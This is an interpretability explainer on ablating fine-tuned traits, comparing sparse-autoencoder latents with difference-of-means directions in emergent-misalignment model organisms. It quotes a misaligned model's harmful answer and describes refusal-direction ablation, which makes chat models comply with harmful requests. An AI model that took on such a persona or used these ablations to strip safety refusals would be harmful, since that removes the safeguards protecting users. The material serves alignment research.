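# Ablating a fine-tuned trait: sparse-autoencoder latents compared with difference-of-means vectors

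## What an ablation test of a fine-tuned trait is meant to show

Ablation means removing part of a neural network to see how its behaviour changes. Researchers use it on language models to find where a model represents a fact, a skill or a trait (a disposition to behave in a certain way across many prompts). The method works well for traits that come from fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a small set of examples, because there is a version of the model without the trait to compare against. The researcher picks a component of the model's internal activity that might carry the trait, removes it while the model writes its answers, and checks whether the behaviour goes away.

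The component removed in an ablation test is usually either a difference-of-means vector, which is one average of the model's activity subtracted from another, or a few latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks that activity down into learned parts. Removing one can have a different effect on the trait than removing the other. How to interpret that difference depends on what removing a component can show.

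### The residual stream and the trait

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, maintains a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model used repeatedly in these experiments, has 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. The value of the stream at one layer and one token is an activation, which can be pictured as an arrow in 5,120-dimensional space. Much interpretability work assumes that some directions in this space represent concepts, and that the further an activation extends along such a direction, the more of the concept is present. Removing a component means changing the activation so that later layers receive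 a version without that component.

To test such methods, researchers often build a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known trait. The best-studied organisms show emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it advocated harm when asked questions unrelated to programming. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and answered one open-ended question with "First, consider stealing from him to gain leverage" (*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, 2026). Whether the examples are wrong matters more than their subject. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues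 trained GPT-4o on incorrect and on correct advice in the same fields, and only the incorrect advice made it broadly misaligned.

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 bad medical answers mixed with as many ordinary chat examples, then drew 20 answers to each of 56 questions. Over three training runs, 28.5% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned. The trait is therefore a higher probability of harmful answers, and most of the model's answers are still acceptable. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), six models learned from bad advice mixed half and half with chat data, but only one, Qwen3-8B with risky financial advice, showed appreciable misalignment (18%). The paper attributes this to the chat data suppressing the effect, but that cannot be the full explanation, because Epifano used the same proportions on another model and did find misalignment.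 An experimenter therefore has to confirm that the trait is present before trying to remove it.

A model trained on bad medical advice will give bad medical advice, but that alone is not evidence of a broad trait. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes, that appears both on prompts and in content outside the training domain, and that does not come from a loss of capability. Researchers disagree about why narrow training has this broad effect. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a general "bad character" already in the model, others that the model infers an intent behind the data, and others that the cause lies in the training process itself. Ablation is most relevant to the first explanation, because if one representation drives the harmful answers to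 unrelated questions, researchers should be able to find and remove it.

### Two kinds of component, and two kinds of contrast

To build a difference-of-means vector, a researcher starts with examples labeled as showing the trait or not, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a single direction.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers train it to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, and it fires strongly on some texts and not at all on most. After training, someone reads the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and names it. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations over a sample of its pre-training text and got 2.1 million latents, one of which they later named "toxic persona". To choose which few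 to test, they also compared activations, ranking latents by how much each one's average firing rose after fine-tuning.

This is where a confusion can creep in, since "mean difference" may refer to either of two subtractions. Write $h_M(x)$ for the activation of the original model on text $x$, and $h_{M'}(x)$ for that of the fine-tuned model. Comparing models gives

$$d_{\text{model}} = \operatorname{mean}_x h_{M'}(x) - \operatorname{mean}_x h_M(x),$$

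where both models receive the same prompts. Comparing responses gives

$$d_{\text{trait}} = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in T} h(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{x \in O} h(x),$$

where one model processes a set $T$ of trait-showing responses and a set $O$ of ordinary ones.

The comparison between models, a form of model diffing, picks up everything that fine-tuning changed, including a new tone or a habit of short answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts, so much of such a vector's content may be present whatever the question. The comparison between responses leaves out changes that affect all the model's answers alike, but it picks up any other difference between harmful and harmless text, such as more frequent mentions of crime in harmful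 answers. This extra content could cause either kind of vector to pass or fail an ablation test.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a variant that controls for wording. The original model reads one fixed response twice, once after a system prompt that presents the writer as reckless and once after a prompt that presents the writer as careful. Because the response contains the same tokens both times, the difference between the two averages reflects the prompt's description of the writer, not the content of the response. Nadaf points out that this does not prove that the model would act on that description. Proving that requires intervening on the model.

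### Sufficiency and necessity

A researcher can add the component to a model that lacks the trait or remove it from a model that has the trait. If adding it leads to harmful answers, that is evidence that the component is sufficient for the trait. If removing it stops the harmful answers, that is evidence that the component is necessary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) qualifies both inferences. Removal is evidence of necessity only on the prompts tested, and addition is evidence of sufficiency only in a given context, because adding the component may bypass the computation that would normally have produced it.

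In the standard example, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) identified and removed a direction in several open-weight chat models. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general capability tests changed little. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this as the kind of evidence that a claim about mechanism needs, because it combines a targeted intervention, a hypothesis that could have failed, and a check for general damage. Results are often less clean. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a direction at all 80 layers of a model cut the rate of one unusual type of response from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 on one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 on the other, so most but not all of the behaviour depended on the direction.

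A component can also be sufficient for a trait without being necessary for it. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever the sum of two components exceeds 1, and fine-tuning has set each of them to 2. Adding either one to the original model produces the trait, but removing either one from the fine-tuned model changes nothing, because the other still contributes 2. A researcher who only added components would attribute the trait to whichever one they tried first, and a researcher who only removed them would attribute it to neither. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified network. The effect of copying a component in from another input depends on how much the component differs between the two inputs, the effect of removing it depends on its value in the current input, and neither quantity limits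 the other.

A model needs some components to produce any fluent answer, and removing one of those will stop harmful answers along with the rest. Even when the damage is specific, showing that a component is necessary does not identify what information it carries or why the model needs it, as *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) notes. Ablation tests therefore usually also remove a random direction for comparison and measure how the removal affects behaviour unrelated to the trait.

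Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, goes further and argues that removing a single direction does not test necessity, in the sense of whether the model needs the information. An activation might hold the same quantity twice, as $h = (y, y)$. Deleting the first coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and $y$ can still be recovered from the second. If later layers read the first coordinate, performance collapses although the information is intact. If they read the second, performance does not change, although the model may depend on $y$ entirely. Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on formal tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets nest. Deleting the direction that a probe (a simple classifier fitted to activations) used for the nesting depth reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe fitted to the altered activations read the depth as well as before.

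Jiang's experiments do not cover fine-tuned dispositions, which may be represented less redundantly than bracket depth. But the two-coordinate argument applies to any model, and it limits what an ablation can show about a trait. A fall in harmful answers shows that the model was relying on the component to produce them, but the trait may also be represented elsewhere. The component may represent the trait even if ablating it has no effect.

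The timing of the removal also matters. Removing a component after fine-tuning tests whether the model needs it to express the trait. Nadaf also kept a component removed throughout fine-tuning, which tests whether the trait can form without it. The results of the two experiments differed greatly in size.

### Scoring the answers

Researchers normally use another language model to measure whether "the behaviour goes away". This judge reads each question and answer and gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. Under the coherence prompt reproduced in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), text that is not valid English scores 0, a rambling answer scores 50, and a completely incorrect answer can still score 100. Nadaf counts an answer as broadly misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50.

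The coherence threshold is needed because a judge tends to give garbled text a low alignment score, so without it a model would look more misaligned the more it broke down. But the threshold can also make a broken model look less misaligned, because incoherent answers no longer count as misaligned. When Nadaf added a component to the original model at increasing strength, the share of misaligned answers rose to 45%, then fell to about 5% at the next step. At that step, fewer than 5% of the answers were still coherent, and 87% of those were misaligned. A destructive ablation could produce the same drop and be mistaken for a cure, so a study has to report the share of coherent answers alongside the misalignment rate. Studies also differ in the denominator they use for that rate. Epifano, for example, divides by coherent answers only.

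Some answers that pass both thresholds are still on the subject of the fine-tuning data. In one of Nadaf's experiments, excluding them lowered the rate from 34% to 23%.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored one set of answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on a threshold, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Nadaf's data suggest why the threshold rule can matter so much. The judge gave only ten distinct alignment scores across 2,100 answers, and more than four fifths of the answers scored either 20, just under the cut-off, or 30, exactly on it. Rates also depend on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. Wang and colleagues use their own, stricter grader and replace each incoherent answer with a new one, so their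 percentages aren't directly comparable with the others either.

Judges can still be useful. Epifano's two main judges agreed closely on which answers were misaligned (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.87 between a judge and human raters, though for misalignment caused by examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Comparing results before and after an ablation is fairly reliable if the questions, judge and thresholds stay the same, but small differences remain doubtful.

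For small differences Nadaf uses another measure, a log-probability margin. Each prompt $q_i$ comes with two fixed continuations of similar length, a misaligned one $a_i^+$ and an aligned one $a_i^-$, and the margin is the average over all prompt-and-continuation pairs $B$ of how much more probable the model finds the misaligned one:

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_i \left[ \log p(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^- \mid q_i) \right].$$

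Nadaf gives three reasons for using the margin instead of judged rates. The judge's scores are so coarse that a rate with a cut-off at 30 mostly counts how often the judge gave one particular score. The judged rates also failed to separate models trained on insecure code from models trained on the same code with an educational framing, a contrast Betley and colleagues had found decisive. Finally, the margin is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change to the model's weights would move it, which is impossible with a count of answers.

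However, the margin measures a preference between prepared texts, not what the model writes on its own. It can also change for reasons unrelated to misalignment, because the probability of the aligned continuation may rise or fall while that of the misaligned one stays the same. In one series of Nadaf's fine-tunes, the aligned continuations became more probable every time, even after training on bad data, for reasons Nadaf could not identify.

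## What each method removes from an activation

Directional ablation and latent ablation both subtract a vector from the activation at each token. Directional ablation subtracts the activation's entire component along one direction, regardless of what produced it, while latent ablation subtracts only what the SAE attributes to the chosen latents at that token. The two methods can therefore remove very different amounts from the same activation.

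### Removing a direction

Let $h$ be an activation and $v$ the difference-of-means vector for the trait. Dividing $v$ by its length $\|v\|$ gives $\hat v$, a vector of length 1 that points the same way. The dot product $h \cdot \hat v$ (multiply matching entries and add up the results) is a single number that measures how far $h$ extends along that direction. Directional ablation subtracts that whole component:

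$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v.$$

After ablation, $h' \cdot \hat v = 0$ for every activation, and the component of $h$ orthogonal to $\hat v$ is unchanged. The operation doesn't depend on the length of $v$, which is the distance between the two averages.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, apply this formula at every token position and every layer, both before and after the layer's attention step, so that no later layer can write the component back. They show that replacing each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - \hat v \hat v^\top W$ has the same effect, because the model then never produces the component. They choose their vector from many candidates, one for each combination of layer and token position, using several positions after the user's instruction. On a small validation set, they select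 the candidate that best removes refusal when ablated and induces it when added, with little other change in behaviour, so the direction used in the main experiment has already worked in a smaller version of it.

An SAE is trained on activations from one layer, so latent ablation usually acts only at that layer, and later layers may rebuild what it removed. A study that ablates a direction at all layers but latents at only one varies both the ablation method and the number of layers.

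### Removing latents

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, write a generic SAE in two steps. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of latent values,

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a fixed bias vector and $\sigma$ is a function that never outputs a negative number. The decoder then adds up one direction $d_i$ for each latent, scaled by that latent's value $f_i(h)$, plus another fixed bias $b_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction error $\varepsilon(h)$ is whatever is left over, so by definition

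$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i + \varepsilon(h).$$

For a chosen set $S$ of latents, latent ablation is

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) use this formula for their ablations in *Decodability is Not Causality*. If none of the chosen latents fires, the activation does not change. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) prefers ablation to other interventions because ablation has no strength to tune, which is equally true of directional ablation. With latent ablation, the experimenter's choice is which latents to ablate.

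Some implementations take a different route to what looks like the same result. They encode $h$, set the chosen latents to zero, decode, and put the edited reconstruction in place of $h$. But this gives

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(h)\, d_i - \varepsilon(h),$$

so it also throws away the reconstruction error, and the behaviour may change because of that loss. The error is often not small: in the SAE that Tiwari and colleagues used, the normalized squared error was 0.21. As *A is for Absorption* (2024) explains, the error affects later parts of the model and can change its output, and adding it back prevents this. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) does so by storing the error before editing the latents, decoding the edited list, and then adding the stored error to the result. The two $\varepsilon(h)$ terms cancel, which makes this procedure identical to the subtraction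 formula.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, handle the error differently. They run the rest of the model once on the full reconstruction and once on the reconstruction without the latent, then compare the outputs. Both runs lack the error, so it cannot account for a difference between them. But if part of a fine-tuned trait lies in the error, the run on the full reconstruction may already show less of the trait than the real model does.

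The subtraction always moves the activation along $d_i$, but its effect on the output can vary with context. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed. Few latents produced changes along a single direction. Latents involved in copying or rule-following had especially scattered effects, presumably because the right output depends on what the model must copy in each prompt. Later layers respond nonlinearly to directional ablation too, so no formula for the change at one layer predicts the change in behaviour.

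*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* notes that removing latents one at a time can also miss redundant ones. Ablating a set of latents avoids this only if the set includes all the redundant ones.

A third operation borrows from both methods. It takes a latent's decoder direction and projects it out:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat d_i)\,\hat d_i, \qquad \hat d_i = d_i / \|d_i\|.$$

The SAE supplies the direction here, but the encoder no longer decides how much to remove. If $d_i$ already has length 1, the amount is

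$$h \cdot d_i = f_i(h) + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(h)\,(d_j \cdot d_i) + b_{\text{dec}} \cdot d_i + \varepsilon(h) \cdot d_i.$$

Only the first term is the latent's own contribution. The others come from latents whose directions overlap with $d_i$, from the decoder bias and from the error. Projecting out $d_i$ can therefore change an activation even when latent $i$ is inactive. The effect of "ablating a latent" depends on whether a study subtracted $f_i(h)\,d_i$ or projected out $d_i$.

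### Subtracting a constant

Steering adds a fixed vector at every token. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write it as $h' = h + \alpha s$, where $s$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign. Steering against the trait with strength $\alpha > 0$ gives

$$h' = h - \alpha \hat v, \qquad h' \cdot \hat v = h \cdot \hat v - \alpha.$$

Subtracting a fixed $\alpha \hat v$ matches directional ablation only at tokens where $h \cdot \hat v = \alpha$. If the component is larger than $\alpha$, some of it remains, and if it is smaller, the subtraction leaves a component in the opposite direction. The same mismatch occurs with a latent's decoder direction, because $\alpha d_i$ is subtracted at every token, including the many where the latent contributes nothing.

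This overshoot weakens negative steering as a test of necessity. Suppose $\hat v$ runs from careful answers to reckless ones, but a fine-tuned model's harmful answers depend on some other component. Pushing the model far towards the careful end could still stop those answers by adding an opposing influence, whereas setting the component along $\hat v$ to zero would leave them in place. Some methods reverse the component on purpose. Gaintseva and colleagues describe subtracting it twice, $h' = h - 2(h \cdot \hat s)\hat s$, to switch one concept to another. This turns the presence of a concept into its opposite.

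Steering and ablation can also give different impressions of how many components a behaviour has. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed refusal directions for eleven categories of refusal and found that they were distinct. Ablation showed that other refusal components remained. Steering results alone would suggest a single mechanism, because steering along any of the directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

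### Dividing a mean difference among latents

The identity for $h$ makes it possible to express a difference-of-means vector in terms of latents. Average both sides over the trait-showing responses, average them again over the ordinary responses, and subtract. The decoder bias is the same in both averages and cancels. Writing $\Delta$ for the trait average minus the ordinary average,

$$v = \Delta h = \sum_i \Delta f_i\, d_i + \Delta \varepsilon.$$

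The equation is exact even for a poor SAE, because the error term contains whatever the latents fail to capture. It also holds when comparing the original and fine-tuned models, provided the same SAE encodes both. If that SAE was trained only on the original model, $\Delta\varepsilon$ may contain much of what fine-tuning added.

Taking the dot product of both sides with $v$ and dividing by $\|v\|^2$ turns the equation into a set of shares that add up to 1:

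$$1 = \sum_i \frac{\Delta f_i\,(d_i \cdot v)}{\|v\|^2} + \frac{\Delta\varepsilon \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}.$$

If an experimenter ablates the latents in $S$ on both sets of responses, the difference between the averages becomes $v - \sum_{i \in S} \Delta f_i\, d_i$. What remains can include contributions from latents outside $S$ and from the reconstruction error, which ablating latents cannot remove. $\Delta f_i$ may also be negative, meaning that latent $i$ fires less on trait-showing text than on ordinary text. Ablating such a latent silences it on both kinds of text and cannot restore the missing activity on trait-showing text.

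A small example puts numbers on this. Take activations with three entries and an SAE with two latents, whose decoder directions are $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. On text that shows the trait, the average activation is $2d_1 + 1d_2$ plus a reconstruction error of $(0, 0, 1)$. On neutral text the average is zero. Then

$$v = (2.6,\ 0.8,\ 1), \qquad \|v\|^2 = 8.4, \qquad \|v\| \approx 2.90.$$

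Latent 1 accounts for 62% of the difference ($2 \times 2.6 / 8.4$), latent 2 for 26% ($2.2/8.4$), and the error for 12% ($1/8.4$). We can test for side effects on a benign activation, $3d_2 = (1.8, 2.4, 0)$, which has length 3 and on which only latent 2 fires.

| Operation | Component along $v$ left in the trait average | Length of the change to the benign activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate latent 1 | 38% | 0 |
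| Ablate latents 1 and 2 | 12% | 3.00 |
| Project out $d_1$ | 20% | 1.80 |
| Project out $v$ | 0% | 2.28 |
| Subtract $v$ everywhere | 0% | 2.90 |

Projecting out $v$ is the only form of ablation here that removes the whole difference, but it also removes a component of length 2.28 from a benign activation of length 3. This leaves roughly $(-0.24, 1.77, -0.79)$, where the third entry was zero before the projection. Subtracting $v$ everywhere also removes the difference from the trait average, but it changes the benign activation's component along $v$ from 2.28 to $-0.62$. Ablating latent 1 does not change the benign activation, but it leaves more than a third of the difference in place.

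However, ablating latents spares unrelated text only to the extent that the chosen latents are inactive on it. Adding latent 2 to the ablated set reduces the remainder to 12% but also removes the benign activation entirely.

The percentages describe geometry, and the model's behaviour may not track them. If later layers produce harmful answers only when the component along $v$ is above half its usual size, ablating latent 1 will stop those answers completely. If the harmful answers depend only on the third entry, ablating both latents will have no effect on them, but projecting out $v$ will stop them. If they depend only on latent 1, both methods will seem to work, but the projection will do unnecessary damage elsewhere.

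### Why encoding the vector itself misleads

One could look for the latents that make up $v$ by feeding $v$ into the SAE's encoder and seeing which latents fire. Mayne and colleagues tested this on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, using a published SAE for layer 14. They computed a difference-of-means vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair gave the same multiple-choice question with opposite answers.

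The encoder's output for the steering vector had little to do with corrigibility. Encoding a vector of zeros produced nearly the same list of latents. Latent 4888 came first both times, with a value of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, and latent 15603 came second, with 36.34 and 35.94. The steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's bias outweighed it.

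For two activations $a$ and $c$, the inputs to $\sigma$ are $W_{\text{enc}} a + b_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{enc}} c + b_{\text{enc}}$. The bias cancels when we subtract them, leaving $W_{\text{enc}}(a - c)$. Encoding $a - c$ directly instead gives $W_{\text{enc}}(a - c) + b_{\text{enc}}$.

Making the vector longer does not solve the problem. Ordinary activations contain some components whatever the text, and the encoder's bias exists partly to offset them. Activations on random text, for example, have a strongly negative component in the direction of latent 4888. A bias of 86.20 offsets this and keeps the latent near zero. Taking a difference of means removes the shared component, and rescaling cannot restore it, so the bias has nothing to offset. Mayne and colleagues describe this as steering vectors lying outside the encoder's input distribution.

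Even if the bias caused no problems, the encoder could not fully represent a difference of means, because the difference contains negative amounts of some latents and $\sigma$ cannot output a negative number. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without the target behaviour. The encoder outputs zero for these latents when it receives the difference, so they appear to contribute nothing to it.

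The encoder can also activate the wrong latents in place of those with negative components. Latent 14004 fired strongly on the non-corrigible prompts and not on the corrigible ones, so the steering vector has a negative component in that latent's direction. Latent 3517 rarely fired on either kind of prompt, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of latent 14004 (a cosine similarity of −0.82, where −1 means exactly opposite). The negative component of latent 14004 therefore resembles a positive component of latent 3517, and the encoder activated latent 3517. An experimenter who chose latents this way might ablate latent 3517 and see no effect, because it contributes almost nothing to real activations.

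Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sides separately and subtracting the results. This gives the $\Delta f_i$ of the decomposition above, with their signs intact, and the encoder receives only real activations. They note that each difference then needs two encodings, so the SAE's errors may have more influence. Those errors are the $\Delta\varepsilon$ term in the decomposition.

### What linear erasure guarantees

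Research on concept erasure, which tries to remove information about a label from a representation, provides a mathematical argument for using difference-of-means directions. Let $Z$ be 1 for trait-showing text and 0 for ordinary text. A linear predictor gives each activation $h$ a score $\beta \cdot h + \alpha$, where $\beta$ is a vector of weights and $\alpha$ is a constant. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) say that activations "linearly guard" $Z$ when no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, including the one used in logistic regression.

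They prove that this condition holds exactly when both groups have the same mean activation. For one direction of the proof, if the group means are equal, the predictor's average score is the same in both groups. With a convex loss, replacing every score with that average cannot increase the expected loss, so a constant predictor does at least as well.

An edit of the form $h' = Ph + b$, with $P$ a matrix and $b$ a constant vector, prevents any linear predictor of the label from doing better than a constant exactly when $P$ sends the covariance between activation and label to zero. EleutherAI, the research group where Belrose did this work, showed in a follow-up post that for a yes-or-no label this covariance is $v$ multiplied by the variance of $Z$. The condition is therefore $Pv = 0$, and directional ablation satisfies it. Latent ablation generally does not, because it leaves a difference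 of $v - \sum_{i \in S} \Delta f_i\, d_i$ between the means. Unless that difference is zero, some linear predictor can still do better than a constant. In the worked example, the trait could still be predicted from the third entry after both latents were ablated.

Many edits satisfy $Pv = 0$. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average. When the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations is invertible, and $\mu$ is their overall mean, the formula for a yes-or-no label reduces to

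$$h' = h - \frac{v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}\; v.$$

Like directional ablation, LEACE moves an activation along $v$, but it calculates the amount differently. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, so a large component along $v$ does not always lead to a large subtraction. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result in the special case where activations have zero mean and unit covariance, meaning equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

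EleutherAI also gives an argument for adding or subtracting $v$. Suppose the model uses a linear score, unknown to the researcher, that predicts the researcher's labels at least slightly better than a constant does. EleutherAI proves that the score's weights $\beta$ then have a positive dot product with $v$, so moving an activation along $v$ always raises the score. Any other direction could fail, because $\beta$ might have a large component that opposes it. The difference of means is therefore the safest choice when nobody knows which score the model uses. The argument assumes that the score is linear, and it establishes only the direction in which the score changes, not how the model's written answers change.

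The erasure guarantee is limited even for linear scores. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a score can still rank examples well when the class means are equal. Suppose ordinary texts all score 0, while 90% of trait-showing texts score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both means are 0 and logistic regression gains nothing from the score, yet a trait-showing text scores higher than an ordinary one 90% of the time. The paper also distinguishes equal means over all the data from equal means within each category of a task. Erasure might make the overall means equal while the means for harmful and ordinary answers about medicine, for example, still differ.

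Nonlinear information can survive as well, or even become easier to extract. EleutherAI describes a version of LEACE for cases where the label of each example is known. When the two groups are the same size, it subtracts $v/2$ from every trait-showing activation and adds $v/2$ to every ordinary one. No linear predictor of the label can then do better than a constant prediction. But in preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on such data often recovered the label better than networks trained on the original data, because the edit depends on the label. LEACE and directional ablation do not use the label of the example they edit, so they cannot add information in this way.

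Two methods that both erase a label from a model's activations can change its behavior by very different amounts. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models. They used LEACE and an older method, SAL, which also guarantees linear erasure but does not adjust for correlations between features. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Belrose and colleagues conclude that if they had used only SAL, they would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

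The choice of method even changed which layer of BERT, an older language model, appeared to matter most for part of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions at a single layer and had its largest effect at layer 11. INLP, an iterative method, removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the information, and its effect peaked at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues call for behavioural tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech, and a fine-tuned trait would be one such concept.

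### Removing to zero or to the ordinary level

Directional ablation sets the component along $\hat v$ to zero, which makes sense if zero is what the model has when the trait is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that it often isn't. Activations tend to lie far from the origin, and the usual level of most behaviours in a model is something other than none. They propose returning the component to its average level on examples without the behaviour. With $\mu_O$ for the mean activation on ordinary text, affine ablation is

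$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu_O) \cdot \hat v\big)\,\hat v.$$

Suppose the average component along $\hat v$ is 4 for ordinary activations and 6.9 for trait-showing ones. Zero ablation sets both to 0, a level neither group normally has, and shifts ordinary activations by 4 on average to remove a difference of 2.9. Affine ablation brings the trait-showing activations to 4 and leaves the ordinary average unchanged.

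Marshall and colleagues tested their method on refusal in ten open-weight models, editing a single layer near the middle of each. Their full method also adds back a chosen multiple of $v$, which lets them turn refusal on as well as off. The clearest evidence came from an RWKV model, which is recurrent rather than a transformer. Zero ablation made it write strings of digits and fragments, while affine ablation produced fluent text that complied with the harmful request. They inspected the activations and found that zero ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

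Zero ablation worked across the 13 transformer chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, so the correction is not always necessary. It matters most when the ordinary component is large. The erasure guarantee does not reveal such cases, because the condition $Pv = 0$ does not involve the constant $b$, which is the only difference between zero and affine ablation. Both methods therefore satisfy the guarantee, even in the model where one of them produced nonsense.

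LEACE also has a constant, but uses it to keep the overall mean of the data unchanged, so both groups end up at that mean. If half of the data shows the trait, the component ends up halfway between the ordinary level and the trait level. The ordinary level is a more natural target for removing a trait. In preliminary experiments, Marshall and colleagues found that more sophisticated erasure methods such as LEACE did not improve their control over refusal and often worsened it.

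The choice of default level matters less often for latents, because most of them are inactive on most text and their ordinary value is zero. It does matter for a latent that fires throughout ordinary text and fires more strongly after fine-tuning. Setting that latent to zero removes more than fine-tuning added, while setting it to its ordinary average would be equivalent to affine ablation.

Affine ablation doesn't make a direction more specific. In the worked example, the neutral average is already zero, so affine ablation is the same as zero ablation, and both remove 2.28 from the benign activation.

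## How splitting and reconstruction error weaken latent ablation

The SAE in the worked example had two latents, and one of them held most of the trait. Real SAEs have thousands or millions of latents, and they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately while keeping few latents active on each token. This objective doesn't require one latent per concept, so the SAE that meets it best may spread a concept over several latents or leave part of it out. An experimenter who ablates a single latent will then underestimate how much the trait depends on the concept.

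### Splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using SAEs of several sizes trained on a one-layer transformer. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing binary data as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that decode to ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

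The effect of ablating a base64 latent depends on the dictionary, even when the model is the same. The smallest dictionary has only one base64 latent, and ablating it removes the concept wherever that latent fires. The middle dictionary has separate base64 latents for letters and digits, so ablating the letter latent leaves the concept in place on digits. The two latents also predict largely the same next tokens, so if both fire on a token and one is ablated, the other can partly make up for the loss.

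Researchers estimate how many latents share a concept by training simple classifiers on them. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, trains a classifier on the single most useful latent, then on two, then on three. If adding a latent raises the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalizes both misses and false alarms) by more than a set threshold, that latent counts as another part of the concept. Published averages range from about 1.5 to 3 latents per concept. Those figures come from narrow concepts such as the first letter of a word, and a broad disposition to give harmful advice could involve more.

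Larger dictionaries can capture new information as well as divide old latents into finer ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether reconstruction improved or worsened. Some latents improved it, so they must have carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated information already there, and some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once.

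To explain such combinations, Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and would represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, and would represent the same square with one. Removing "blue" from the larger SAE would take three ablations instead of one, and would also delete the shape of every blue object. Splitting can therefore make latent ablation less specific as well as less complete.

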